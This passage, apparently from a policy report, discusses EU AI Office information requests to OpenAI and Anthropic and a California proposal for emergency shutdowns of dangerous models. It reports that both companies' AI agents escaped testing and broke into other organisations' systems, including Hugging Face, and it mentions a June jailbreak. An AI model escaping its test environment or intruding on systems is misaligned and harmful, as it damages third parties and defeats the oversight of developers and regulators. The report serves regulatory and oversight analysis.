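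The Commission has so far used only the mildest of these powers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first requests on 24 August, five days earlier than the date in Mondaq's account. They were titled "Simple request for information", which is slightly misleading because Article 91 obliges the provider to answer. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, after both companies' agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

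The October requests exposed a dispute about what the Act covers. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market, which would exclude the agents, since they were still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the rules do not apply during testing but apply once a model escapes the test and affects the European market. That reading is sensible for preventing harm, since an AI agent's attack harms the victim whether or not the developer had released the agent. But it lets the Commission act only after the escape, when a dangerous model may already have done the damage.

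In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. According to unnamed sources cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, it was planning formal investigations of both companies, but the decision could slip to January. The break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had happened in July. Taking nearly five months is reasonable when investigating a past incident but much too slow for stopping one in progress.

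### California's proposed emergency power

A California proposal would combine the speed of the June order with some of the EU's safeguards. On 16 November a state agency recommended that officials be able to halt a model if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control of it. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026), a shutdown order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger had passed. The state's emergency office would investigate every shutdown afterwards.

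The proposal would also address the lack of shared evidence by having licensed independent organisations test advanced models continuously and give regulators their unedited findings. Officials would then not have to rely on a warning from another company or on the developer's word. The public evidence about the June jailbreak would not have made the required compelling case for imminent catastrophe, but adding the classified evidence might have, and a judge could have examined that evidence in private. California officials cannot yet use any of these powers because the recommendations need the legislature's approval.
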